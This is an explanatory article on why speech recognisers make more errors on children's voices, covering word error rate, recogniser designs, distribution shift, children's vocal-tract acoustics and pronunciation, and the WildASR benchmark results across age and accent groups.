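# Speech recognition errors on children's voices and what they show about robustness to underrepresented users

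## How speech recognisers work and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) programs, or recognisers, turn recorded speech into text. They caption videos, take dictation and pass spoken commands to voice assistants. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading recognisers now routinely make fewer than five errors per hundred words on standard test sets. Most of the voices in those test sets belong to adults. Recognisers make many more errors on children's speech, and they make the most on the speech of the youngest children. This well-documented gap bears on the wider problem of how machine learning systems perform for people who are scarce in their training data.

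In one recording from the test set of DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, a 2026 competition to build speech recognisers for children, a child says "firetruck" and the recogniser transcribes it as "why do not you wear". *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, lists this among the worst results, with a word error rate of 500%.

Word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's output with a reference transcript, which a person has made from the same recording. A scoring program lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the output. A substitution puts a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that the reference lacks. With S, D and I for the number of each, and N for the number of words in the reference:

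WER = (S + D + I) / N

The reference here is one word, "firetruck", so N = 1, and the output has five words. The scorer can pair "firetruck" with any of the five, say "why", and count one substitution. The other four words count as insertions. Nothing is missing, so D = 0. The total is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 errors, and WER is 5 / 1, or 500%. (Deleting "firetruck" and inserting all five words would also work, but that takes six edits, and the scorer uses the fewest edits possible.) Since N counts only the words in the reference, insertions can raise WER without limit.

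The same test set includes a child's fifteen-word sentence about an elephant and a cow who "were not very nice to each other", which a recogniser transcribed perfectly. If it had dropped the "not", this deletion would have reversed the meaning, but the WER would have been 6.7%, or one error in fifteen words, because WER gives every word the same weight.

How recordings are combined also affects the error rate. The usual method divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. For the firetruck and the elephant together, that gives 5 errors in 16 words, or 31%, while averaging the two separate scores gives 250%. Some children's test sets are full of very short recordings. In the CSLU Kids corpus, which Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) analysed in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, the older pupils mostly say single words.

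Before scoring, researchers usually standardise both texts, so that "ten" and "10" do not count as an error. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that their standardising rules cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets. One rule expands contractions, and a similar rule probably produced the odd wording "why do not you wear". If the recogniser's raw output was "why don't you wear", it had four words, and the WER without that rule would have been 400%. Another of their rules deletes "um", "uh" and "hmm". That is harmless in captions, but a clinician counting a child's hesitations would need those words in the transcript.

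### From sound to text

A recogniser receives sound as a waveform, a list of numbers that track the air pressure at the microphone. Whisper uses 16,000 of these numbers per second. A single number can't identify a word, so Whisper first calculates how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies and how this changes over time. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond slice of the waveform and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 slices.

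A neural network called the encoder then converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Each vector represents its own moment using context from the whole clip.

The decoder produces the text, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using both the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced. In the notation of *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), x is the audio, y is the transcript and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. Written out, the probability of a whole transcript is:

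P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Removing the audio input x from the formula leaves an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Radford and colleagues therefore call Whisper's decoder "an audio-conditional language model".

This helps with unclear speech. Suppose a small child says something like "fire chuck", and the sound alone favours "chuck" over "truck" by three to one. In written English, "truck" follows "fire" far more often than "chuck" does, say by a thousand to one. Multiplying the odds favours "truck" by over three hundred to one. The figures are invented, and Whisper does not multiply the odds as a separate step. Training produces one network that combines both kinds of evidence, but the logic is the same.

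The same process can produce words that nobody spoke. When the sound fits no word well, because of noise or because the voice is unlike those in the training data, the recogniser chooses words mostly by how likely they are to occur together in text, so its output tends to be fluent. Researchers call fluent output with no basis in the audio a hallucination. "Why do not you wear" looks like one, although the sound may have contributed "why", which shares a vowel with "fire".

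Radford and colleagues found an example of this while developing Whisper. Many transcripts on the web include the speaker's name, so early versions of Whisper also produced names. These were plausible but almost always wrong, because half a minute of audio rarely reveals who is talking. The team fixed this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on transcripts without names. They report that Whisper still invents text in other ways, sometimes producing transcripts entirely unrelated to the audio.

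Recognisers have particular trouble with very short recordings. Tay and colleagues tested seven leading recognisers on English utterances of fewer than six words and found WERs from 38.7% to 73.9%. They suggest that such clips contain too little sound for the recogniser to work with, that a decoder with strong text statistics may continue the text beyond what the speaker said, and that many training pipelines discard or downweight very short clips.

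Text plays an even larger role in newer recognisers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder with 300 million parameters attached to a language model with 1.7 billion, so most of the network is a text model. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), both from the autumn, describe the same basic arrangement.

### Recognisers without a text decoder

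Some recognisers have no such decoder. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built one from an encoder with a single small layer on top. They first trained the encoder on untranscribed audio, hiding about half of each recording and rewarding the network for distinguishing the true content of each gap from 100 decoys. Then they fine-tuned it on transcribed speech. The added layer outputs a letter or a blank for every 20 milliseconds of sound, and a fixed rule produces the transcript by merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks. This method is called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. No letter depends directly on earlier letters, but the encoder processes the whole recording and can pick up some regularities of language that way.

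A recogniser of this kind tends to spell words as they sound. After ten minutes of transcribed training speech, wav2vec 2.0 turned "could" into "coud", and after ten hours it still turned "Phoebe" into "feeby". These count as full errors, although a reader can recover the word by saying it aloud. A reader could not recover "firetruck" when it is transcribed as "why do not you wear".

Baevski and colleagues also tried adding a separate language model to choose among candidate spellings. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech for training, this cut WER on clean audiobook recordings from 38.3% to 4.6%. With 960 hours, it cut WER from 2.1% to 1.6%. The language model therefore helped most when the recogniser had the least transcribed speech to train on. If that carries over to children, recognisers will depend most on the language model for the speakers whose sounds they handle worst.

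One might then expect recognisers with decoders to insert more words when the speaker is a young child. Singh and colleagues split the errors by type for kindergarten children, aged five to six, in the CSLU Kids corpus:

| Recogniser | Design | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | encoder and decoder | 34.8% | 2.4% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | encoder only | 46.8% | 7.6% | 12.4% | 66.8% |
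| MMS | encoder only | 62.0% | 7.6% | 52.7% | 122.4% |

With the younger children, Whisper inserted nearly four times as many words as wav2vec 2.0. By fifth grade Whisper inserted fewer, at 2.7% compared with 5.2% for wav2vec 2.0. But MMS, a multilingual recogniser with no decoder, inserted more than either of them at both ages, so a decoder cannot be the only cause of insertions. Some insertions also come from splitting a word rather than inventing one. Writing "any one" for "anyone" counts as one substitution and one insertion, and is a typical error for a model that spells words by their sound.

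### Distribution shift

In a comparison by Radford and colleagues, large versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. But on thirteen other test sets, which included phone calls and meetings, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The wav2vec 2.0 model was trained to transcribe on LibriSpeech itself, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web. Radford and colleagues could not determine how much of Whisper's advantage came from its encoder and how much from its decoder.

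The drop in accuracy from one test set to another is caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. To describe what has shifted in speech, let x be a recording and y its correct transcript. Then p(x) describes how often different sounds occur, p(y) describes how often different words occur, and p(y given x) describes which transcript counts as correct for a given recording.

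Children's speech has a different distribution of sounds, p(x), from adults' speech, even when the words are the same. Children's vocal folds vibrate faster, which gives them a higher fundamental frequency, heard as pitch, and their rhythm is less regular. When a four-year-old and her father both say "firetruck", the sounds differ, but any listener would write down the same word. Machine-learning textbooks call this covariate shift, meaning that p(x) changes but the correct transcription of a given sound does not.

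Children also change p(y), because they say different things from adults. "Goed", for example, hardly ever occurs in adult transcripts. Even if a child's voice sounded exactly like an adult's, a decoder trained on adult text would still be likely to get "goed" wrong, because it gives "went" or "good" a much higher probability. This is called label shift. In real recordings it almost always comes with a change in the sounds, since different words sound different.

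Synthetic speech can help show why recognisers make more errors on children's voices. Tay and colleagues took transcripts of real English child recordings and had a speech generator read them in childlike voices. Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 3.7% on the synthetic versions and 21.7% on the real children. The difference cannot come from the words, which were identical, and pitch probably explains little of it, since the generator imitated children's pitch. The synthetic voices lacked the hesitation and unsteady articulation of real children.

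"Pasketti", the child's word for spaghetti that gave the competition its name, illustrates concept shift, a change in p(y given x). In a forum thread titled *Clarification on rules*, started by the competitor adengit, the organisers confirmed that the right transcript is generally the word the child intended, so "pasketti" becomes "spaghetti". A speech therapist may need a verbatim transcript that keeps the mispronunciation, in which case "spaghetti" would be the wrong output for the same recording. Extra recordings labelled under the old rule would not fix this, so new transcripts have to be written. The rule can also vary within a single dataset, and the organisers warned competitors to expect some variation because the recordings came from several sources with different transcription practices.

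### What makes a group underrepresented

A user group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is well below its share of the people who use the software or would use it if it worked for them. The definition includes potential users because people whom a recogniser constantly misunderstands tend to give up on it, so a count of current users would miss them. A group can also be scarce in the test data, so that its errors hardly affect the published score.

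A large group can still be underrepresented. Singh and colleagues count children among the main daily users of phones and tablets, but Tay and colleagues point out that the speech corpora behind most recognisers consist largely of working-age adults. The competition's organisers assembled about 515 hours of transcribed child speech, which is a lot for the field. Whisper's training set is about 1,300 times as large, and the encoder of Qwen3-ASR trained on roughly 40 million hours. Both training sets presumably include some children, but we can't tell how many from the total hours.

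Radford and colleagues found that, across the languages they tested, WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data in a language. A shortage of children's recordings should raise WER less than a shortage of recordings in a whole language, because children share a language with the adults who supply most of the data.

Children are also unusually convenient to study because age is easy to record, so researchers can track errors from kindergarten to the end of school instead of comparing two crude groups. Many of the differences between children's and adults' voices are physical quantities that researchers can measure and even adjust. A 2010 study of the mismatch, *Exploring the Effect of Differences in the Acoustic Correlates*, corrected for formant frequencies (the resonances of the vocal tract) and cut WER on an adult test set from 13.28% to 4.22%. Further corrections for pitch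 and speaking rate only lowered it to 4.04%. In 2020, after deep learning had transformed the rest of the field, Yu, Yao and colleagues still reported in *The SLT 2021 Children Speech Recognition Challenge* that recognition of children lagged behind.

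## How children's speech differs from adults'

A child has shorter vocal folds than an adult and a shorter vocal tract, the passage from the larynx through the throat and mouth to the lips. During a vowel, the folds open and close a hundred or more times a second, producing a buzz with energy at the fundamental frequency and at every multiple of it, called harmonics. The tract strengthens the harmonics near its resonant frequencies, called formants, and weakens the rest. Because pitch comes from the folds and formants come from the tract, one can change without the other. For example, a man singing falsetto at 300 Hz has a small child's pitch but still has adult formants.

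### Shorter tracts and higher formants

The simplest model of the vocal tract is a straight tube of constant width, with a closed end at the larynx and an open end at the lips. Sound waves bounce back and forth between the ends, and the tube resonates at the frequencies where the returning waves reinforce the outgoing ones. Air cannot move through the closed end, and it moves most freely at the open end. The longest wave that meets both conditions has a quarter of its wavelength inside the tube. The next has three quarters, the one after that has five quarters, and so on. For the nth resonance of a tube of length L, then, L is (2n − 1) quarters of a wavelength. Frequency is the speed of sound, c, divided by the wavelength, which gives:

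F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

Sound travels at about 350 metres per second in the warm, damp air of the vocal tract. An adult tract of 17.5 cm has its first formant at 350 / (4 × 0.175), or 500 Hz, and the next two at 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A child's tract of 12.5 cm has its first three at 700, 2,100 and 3,500 Hz. Each of the child's formants is 1.4 times the adult's because the adult's tract is 1.4 times as long.

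The child's 12.5 cm vocal tract in the example fits a child of about seven. Vorperian, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Developmental Sexual Dimorphism of the Oral and Pharyngeal Portions*, measured the vocal tract on 605 medical scans of people from birth to age 19. Between the ages of five and nine, the average length was 12.5 cm for girls and 12.7 cm for boys. The adult in the example is a man. *Adults' Perception of Children's Vowel Production* puts the average tract at 17 to 18 cm for men and 14 to 14.5 cm for women.

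Putting the scanned lengths into the formula gives these formants, rounded to the nearest 10 Hz:

| Speaker | Tract length | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 17.5 cm | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Young woman, 15 to 19 | 15.1 cm | 580 | 1,740 | 2,900 | 4,060 |
| Child of about seven | 12.5 cm | 700 | 2,100 | 3,500 | 4,900 |
| Child under five | 10.7 cm | 820 | 2,450 | 4,090 | 5,720 |

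Recognisers train on women's voices as well as men's, so the young woman's row is also a relevant comparison. The seven-year-old's formants are 40% above the man's but only about 21% above hers. Children aged 10 to 14 have vocal tracts of 13.9 cm on average, which puts their formants just 9% above hers. For under-fives the gap is 41%, but that average covers very different children, since the tract grows by about 3 cm in the first five years, according to *Anatomic development of the upper airway during the first five years*. An older child's formants are therefore close to those of voices in the training data, while a toddler's are far from any adult's.

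A tube of constant width describes only one vowel well, the neutral one at the end of "sofa". For other vowels, the tongue and jaw change the tube's shape, which moves the formants. The vowel in "heed", for example, has a low first formant and a high second one. But the model works well when averaged over many vowels. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* estimated tract length from measured adult formants and got 17.7 cm for men and 15.0 cm for women, close to the anatomical figures.

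This shift could easily cause a recogniser to confuse vowels. A child's neutral vowel, at 700 and 2,100 Hz, is closer to an adult's vowel in "head" or "had" than to an adult's neutral vowel. But the second formant of the neutral vowel is three times the first in both the child and the man, so a listener or program that uses ratios does not need to adjust for the speaker's size, provided that every formant shifts by the same factor.

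### Why one scaling factor is not enough

As children grow, their formants do not all shift by the same factor, because the throat and the mouth grow at different rates. Between the 5-to-9 and 15-to-19 age groups, the vertical part of boys' vocal tracts, from the vocal folds up to the level of the palate, lengthens from 5.9 to 9.0 cm (53%). The horizontal part, from the lips to the back wall of the throat, lengthens from 8.6 to 10.0 cm (16%). In girls, the throat lengthens by 30% and the mouth by 15%. A seven-year-old boy's vocal tract therefore has different proportions from a man's, with a nearly full-sized mouth and a short throat.

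The formants depend on these parts to different degrees, which vary by vowel. In *Corner vowels in males and females ages 4 to 20 years*, Vorperian, Kent and colleagues (2019) compared four-year-old boys with men on the vowel in "bead". The boys' first formant was 1.42 times as high as the men's, and their fourth was 1.57 times as high. Dividing every frequency in a boy's voice by 1.42 would correct his first formant but leave his fourth 11% too high, which is about 370 Hz if the man's fourth formant is at 3,500 Hz.

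Researchers disagree about how much uneven growth affects the sound. *Analysis of children's speech. Pitch and formant frequency* (Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan, 1997) concluded that a linear scaling of tract length explains how formants change with age. *A practical guide to calculating vocal tract length and scale-invariant formant patterns* (Anikin, Barreda and Reby, 2023) notes that most models use a single constant, and that this may better describe how people hear vowels. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a single factor of about 1.5 would remove most of the mismatch, bringing both formants in "bead" to within about 6% of the men's values. The remaining mismatch varies by vowel and formant, so no single factor can remove it.

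The tube model fails more badly for infants. The vocal tract lengthens by about 2 cm in the first two years of life, so the formants should fall according to the formula. In *Anatomic development of the oral and pharyngeal portions of the vocal tract*, Vorperian, Wang and colleagues (2009) discuss several acoustic studies that found no such fall. They suggest that the throat also widens during this time, and that its volume affects the formants as well as its length.

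By the age of four, boys have lower formants than girls in some vowels, although the scans show no significant difference in overall tract length before puberty. The difference in formants may be partly learned, with boys pushing out their lips or lowering their larynx, either of which lengthens the tract. The scans could not have shown this, because the people in them were lying down and breathing quietly. Anatomy may also explain some of the difference, since boys' and girls' mouths differ slightly at this age.

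### Higher pitch and the gaps between harmonics

A formant is a resonance of the vocal tract, and a microphone picks it up only through the harmonics near it. At a fundamental frequency of 300 Hz, which is typical for a young child, the harmonics are at multiples of 300 Hz. A seven-year-old's first formant at 700 Hz then falls between the harmonics at 600 and 900 Hz, with no sound at 700 Hz to reveal it. A man speaking at 110 Hz has more closely spaced harmonics, at 440 and 550 Hz, on either side of his first formant at 500 Hz. Below 4,000 Hz he has 36 harmonics and the child has 13, so there are about a third as many points from which to estimate the shape of the child's vocal tract.

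If a child's pitch rises to 350 Hz during a vowel with a formant at 700 Hz, the second harmonic lands on the formant and becomes much louder. The spectrum changes even though the vowel has not. The lowest frequency bands in a recogniser's spectrogram are much narrower than 300 Hz, so some contain a harmonic while their neighbours contain almost no energy. The bands that contain harmonics change with the pitch.

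This also makes children's formants hard to measure accurately. The standard method, linear prediction, tends to place a formant at the nearest strong harmonic. Chen, Whalen and Shadle (2019), in *F0-induced formant measurement errors result in biased variabilities*, synthesised 470,000 vowels to imitate the statistics of four studies of child development. Because they had chosen the true formants themselves, they could calculate the measurement errors, which were large and systematic. Anikin and colleagues recommend checking every measurement by hand. Vorperian and colleagues inspected each spectrogram of their vowel recordings and left out any formant the examiners could not agree on.

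### What a 4 kHz limit removes

Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so traditional telephone audio, with 8,000 samples per second, contains nothing above 4,000 Hz. In the tube model, that limit keeps all four of the man's formants, the highest at 3,500 Hz, but removes the seven-year-old's fourth, at 4,900 Hz. For a child under five, it also removes the third, at about 4,090 Hz.

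Losing the fourth formant probably isn't a serious problem. A young woman's is at about 4,060 Hz, just above the telephone's limit, and people understand women on the telephone. The first two formants are often enough to identify a vowel. Losing the third matters more, because it helps to characterise "r" and "l", which small children already have trouble with.

*An integrated analysis of speech and gestural characteristics* (Yildirim, Montanari and colleagues, 2003) found the same effect in children aged four to six, recorded while solving puzzles with what they took to be a computer. Within a given range of frequencies, their speech carried significantly less information about which speech sound they were making than that of older children and adults.

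Current recognisers mostly avoid this problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) converted all the audio in *ChildVox*, their benchmark of sounds that children make, to 16,000 samples per second because every model they tested uses that rate. That rate preserves frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, which is enough for all the formants in the table above. The 4,000 Hz limit still applies to telephone calls, and converting a telephone recording to a higher rate does not restore the frequencies above that limit.

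### When children's voices become adult

The best-known measurements come from Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan, who analysed recordings of 56 adults and 436 children aged five and over in the late 1990s. *Analysis of children's speech* (1997) reported that children under ten draw out their speech more than older speakers and vary more in timing and sound. *Acoustics of children's speech* (1999), the fuller account, follows these differences through adolescence. Individual speech sounds shorten quickly between the ages of 9 and 12 and reach adult length at about 12. Pitch and formants take two or three years longer to become as steady as an adult's.

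The later study by Vorperian and colleagues covered 190 speakers aged 4 to 20, who repeated short familiar words such as "sheep", "boot", "cat" and "hot". It extends the record down to age four and up to the end of growth:

| Property | Age at which it reaches adult values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of speech sounds | about 12 | *Acoustics of children's speech* |
| Steadiness of one speaker's pitch and formants | about 14 or 15 | *Acoustics of children's speech* |
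| Average pitch | about 14 in girls, 16 in boys | Vorperian and colleagues |
| Average formants | 14 to 16 in girls, 19 or 20 in boys | Vorperian and colleagues |

Children's speech can overshoot adult values before settling at them. In the 1999 study, fourteen-year-olds had shorter speech sounds than adults and varied less from one utterance to the next.

The studies disagree about when boys' pitch falls. Lee and colleagues found a rapid drop between 12 and 15. Vorperian and colleagues found a gradual decline from about age seven, which roughly halved the frequency (a drop of about an octave) by 16. Both could be right, because each study compared different children at different ages instead of following the same children as they grew. If one boy's voice breaks at 12 and another's at 15, the average pitch across many boys falls gradually even though each boy's pitch falls steeply.

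All these speakers read or repeated prepared material, and the children in Vorperian's study repeated single words after a recording of a man in a quiet room. Everyday speech is probably messier. *Linguistic analysis of spontaneous children speech* (Farantouri, Potamianos and Narayanan, 2008) found significant differences between children's read and spontaneous speech, in both sound and word choice.

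### Variation between children and within one child

Children's speech varies more than adults' both between speakers and within a single speaker. Two seven-year-olds may sound different because one has a longer vocal tract, and a single seven-year-old may say "hot" twice in a row with noticeably different vowels. A recogniser could in principle correct for differences in tract length by estimating each child's from a few words, but this correction does not help when the same child says the same word differently a moment later.

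Vorperian and colleagues designed their recordings to separate variation between speakers from variation within a speaker. They measured variation between speakers by comparing each person's average with those of others of similar age and sex. To measure variation within a speaker, they had everyone say two of the five words for each vowel twice and compared the repetitions. Both kinds mostly declined with age. For most vowels, however, differences in pitch between speakers grew until puberty before shrinking, which makes sense if some 13-year-old boys have men's voices and others don't. Differences in pitch within a speaker were largest in the youngest group, aged four to seven. Vorperian and colleagues attribute the variation between speakers mainly to uneven growth, and the variation within a speaker mainly to immature muscle control.

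In *Identification of natural and synthesized vowels produced by children and adults*, Katz, Assmann and Jenouri (1995) recorded 20 adults and 30 children aged three, five and seven. Pitch varied more in the younger children, consistent with the pattern in older children.

Some of the apparent unsteadiness in children's formants may come from the measurements. If a child's pitch varies between 300 and 350 Hz, a method biased toward the nearest harmonic will show the formant varying too, even if the child's tongue returned to exactly the same place. Chen and colleagues point out that many developmental studies read the decline in variability as a sign of better muscle control, although part of it may reflect falling pitch. Vowel durations are a better guide because measuring them does not require locating a formant, and they also become steadier between the ages of 9 and 12. So young children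 do seem to be less consistent, but the formant figures may exaggerate how much.

Some of the inconsistency also follows a pattern. *Compensatory Strategies in the Developmental Patterns*, a study of English "s", found that children's "s" sounds were closer to the standard form before vowels made with the tongue low, such as the one in "hat", than before vowels made with the tongue high. A model with enough examples could learn this kind of variation because the next vowel predicts it.

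### Pronunciation

Young children also replace, drop and reorder sounds. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives four examples:

- In velar fronting, "cup" becomes "tup". An adult makes "k" by raising the back of the tongue to the soft palate, or velum. The child uses the front of the tongue instead, which produces a "t".
- Syllable deletion turns "banana" into "nana". The lost syllable is the unstressed one before the main stress.
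- In metathesis, sounds trade places, so that "elephant" becomes "ephelant".
- "Pasketti" combines several changes. The "s" of "spaghetti" moves from the start of the word to the middle, and the "g" after it becomes a "k".

These changes look small in writing but cause problems for a recogniser. "Tup" is not a common English word, so a decoder with strong text statistics has some chance of recovering "cup". But a child who fronts velars will also say "tea" for "key" and "tall" for "call". A recogniser can then identify every sound correctly and still get the word wrong. Only the context can reveal the mistake, and there is hardly any context in a one-word answer.

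DrivenData's examples show which changes children make but not how often they make them. Frequency matters because a pattern that affects every "k" a child says causes more recognition errors than an occasional "ephelant". The list also covers only English. Barbaro, Gena and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech*, mention children who say "s" and "z" with the tongue between the teeth, and describe substituted and skipped sounds in general terms. Their work is for speech therapists, who use these pronunciations for diagnosis.

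Children's vowels become stable earlier than their consonants. The classic view is that children master vowels by age four, although Vorperian and colleagues cite evidence that vowels keep maturing until at least age eight.

### Short utterances, new grammar and a growing vocabulary

Children talk in short bursts. *CHILDES-Aligned* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 501,880 clips of children aged six months to 14 years speaking English, cut from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations between children and adults. Half of the clips last 2.25 seconds or less, and nine in ten last no more than about five seconds. The clips contain 2.18 million words in total, an average of just over four words per clip.

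The original utterances were even shorter than that. Zheng and colleagues joined a child's neighbouring utterances into one clip if they were separated by a second or less, and added half a second of padding at each end. They did this because a lone "yeah" or "mhm" is hard to locate in a long recording. Tay and colleagues found that leading recognisers perform poorly on such short recordings even with general English speech.

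Short utterances give a recogniser little context, and forms such as "goed" make that context less reliable. Barbaro and colleagues also mention incomplete sentences, unconventional grammar and playful or imaginative language. In a sentence about a dragon who eats the moon, for example, the surrounding words are little help in identifying a misrecognised word.

Children use a small vocabulary. The whole CHILDES collection contains 20,581 different words, which is not many for two million words of speech from thousands of recordings. A small vocabulary could make recognition easier if the recogniser were limited to it, since there would be fewer words to confuse, but the recogniser chooses from everything it learnt in training, including many words that a four-year-old would never say.

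The predictability of children's speech also depends on the task and the child's age. Farantouri and colleagues measured it with a language model that predicts each word from the one before it, and found that read and spontaneous speech differed. They also report more "language exploration" in the spontaneous speech of girls aged 12 to 14, so children's language does not simply become more regular with age.

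### Are children more disfluent than adults?

Barbaro and colleagues list hesitations, self-corrections and pauses among the features that make children's speech hard to recognise. This claim is common and plausible, but far fewer measurements support it than support the claims about pitch and formants.

A fair comparison of disfluency in children and adults requires both groups to do the same task. Comparing a child describing a picture with an adult reading an audiobook mostly measures the difference between describing and reading. Children are most likely to be more disfluent than adults when reading aloud, because beginners have to work out the words on the page. The difference is less clear in conversation, because a child's one-word answer has much less room for an "um" than an adult's long explanation.

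Whether children or adults appear to hesitate more can depend on whether hesitations are counted per utterance or per word. In an invented example, a child says "um" once in every five utterances of four words each, and an adult says it once in every two utterances of fifteen words each. The adult hesitates more per utterance (0.5 times against 0.2), but the child hesitates more per hundred words (5 times against 3.3). Different kinds of disfluency also need not change together as children get older. False starts may become rarer as children learn to plan their sentences, while fillers may become more common as they learn to hold a listener's attention during a pause. *A review of the acoustic and linguistic properties of children's speech* (Potamianos and Narayanan, 2007) treats filled pauses as a separate age trend in children's speech to machines, alongside sentence length and signs of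 politeness and frustration.

Measurements support the claim that children under ten speak more slowly and with less regular timing than adults, and this affects a recogniser whether or not it counts as disfluency. It is unproven that children are generally more disfluent than adults. Automatic counting won't easily settle the question, because many recognisers leave fillers out of their transcripts.

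### Differences are not yet causes

Nearly all of these features change together as children grow. Between the ages of five and twelve, a child's vocal tract lengthens, speech timing becomes steadier, mispronunciations fade and sentences get longer. If a recogniser makes fewer errors on twelve-year-olds than on five-year-olds, any of these changes could be responsible, and so could something outside the voice, such as how close the child sits to the microphone.

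Larger differences between children's and adults' speech don't necessarily cause more recognition errors. A 40% shift in formants may have little effect if the recogniser has learnt to handle speakers of many sizes, whereas saying "tea" for "key" changes only one consonant but produces a different word. To separate these effects, researchers have to change one property and hold the others constant, for instance by raising the pitch of an adult's recording without shifting its formants.

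## How much worse recognisers do on children

Published error rates on children's speech range from 9% to more than 110%, even among recognisers not retrained on such speech. Much of that spread comes from the recordings and the children's ages, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows who was speaking, what they said and which recogniser transcribed it.

WildASR, a benchmark that Tay and colleagues published in March 2026, tests recognisers on children and on two other groups they might transcribe poorly, older adults and people with accents. It consists of real human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but it compares speaker groups only in English and Chinese, because good recordings of children and older people are scarce in the other two. Seven recognisers transcribed the same clips with the same settings.

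The Chinese figures below are character error rates, which apply the WER formula to characters instead of words because Chinese is written without spaces between words. They are not directly comparable with the English figures.

| Recogniser | Children, English | Older, English | Accented, English | Children, Chinese | Older, Chinese | Accented, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.2% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 55.3% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
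| Whisper Large V3 (OpenAI) | 21.7% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25.1% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 58.6% | 52.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba) | 26.7% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 23.4% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Nova 2 (Deepgram) | 27.4% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 54.4% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Scribe V1 (ElevenLabs) | 29.3% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 65.1% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 29.4% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 39.9% | 36.0% | 40.7% |

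In English, all seven recognisers did far worse on children than on any other group. Their error rates averaged 25.4% on children, 4.3% on accented speakers and 1.3% on older adults. The lowest error rate on children, 18.2%, was more than two and a half times the highest on accented speakers.

The seven recognisers had an average error rate of 49.8% on the Chinese children, who were aged three to five. But they also averaged 39.5% on older Chinese speakers and 44.1% on people with regional accents, and three of them did worse on the accented speakers than on the children.

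Some of the Chinese figures are also unstable. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded instructions, each asking only for a plain transcript. Across these wordings, its error rate on the Chinese children had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. In English, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points for any group. The 58.6% in the table therefore depends heavily on the wording of the instruction, and a difference of a few points between two recognisers in the Chinese columns may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

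### Does scarcity in the training data predict the errors?

Tay and colleagues chose their three groups because all of them are underrepresented in the usual corpora, but in English the recognisers made about twenty times as many errors on children as on older adults. Taken at face value, this means that scarcity in the training data does not by itself predict a group's error rate.

That inference has two problems. First, nobody outside the companies knows how much speech from each group went into most of these recognisers. Older people appear in plenty of interviews, lectures and broadcasts, so the training data may contain much more of their speech than of children's.

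Recordings of one group can also improve recognition of another. A 60-year-old's vocal tract is about as long as it was at 30, so recordings of younger adults help with older ones. They help less with a four-year-old, whose formants are far from any adult's. Even if two groups made up equal shares of the training data, the rest of the data could help one much more than the other.

The Chinese results do suggest that training coverage matters. Qwen2-Audio ranked fourth of seven on English-speaking children, but on Chinese children it had the lowest error rate, 23.4%, compared with 39.9% for the next best recogniser. Tay and colleagues think it probably had broader Chinese training data. If so, the benefit came mostly from Chinese speech in general rather than Chinese children's speech, because Qwen2-Audio's lead was even larger on adults with regional accents (7.5%, compared with 37.9% for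 the next best).

### How fair is the comparison?

The English groups in WildASR come from different corpora. The children's clips come from a 2016 collection made for research on robots that talk to children, and from a second dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The older and accented speakers come from two versions of GLOBE, a corpus of high-quality recordings made for training speech generators, which need clean audio.

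The older adults' recordings seem to be unusually easy. All seven recognisers had error rates between 0.2% and 2.9% on them, but averaged 4.1% on the English part of FLEURS, a standard test set of clean, read sentences. Old age doesn't make speech easier to recognise, so the difference must come from the recordings or the sentences, or perhaps from some recognisers having trained on the same clips.

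"Older" also begins at 50 in the English set, and many people in their fifties are working-age adults, the group that dominates the training data. Tay and colleagues tried to select clips in which age had clearly affected the voice, but the low error rates suggest that those effects were mild. The older Chinese speakers come from a corpus of conversations with what its makers call "super-aged seniors", and the recognisers got 18.6% to 52.6% of the characters wrong on their speech.

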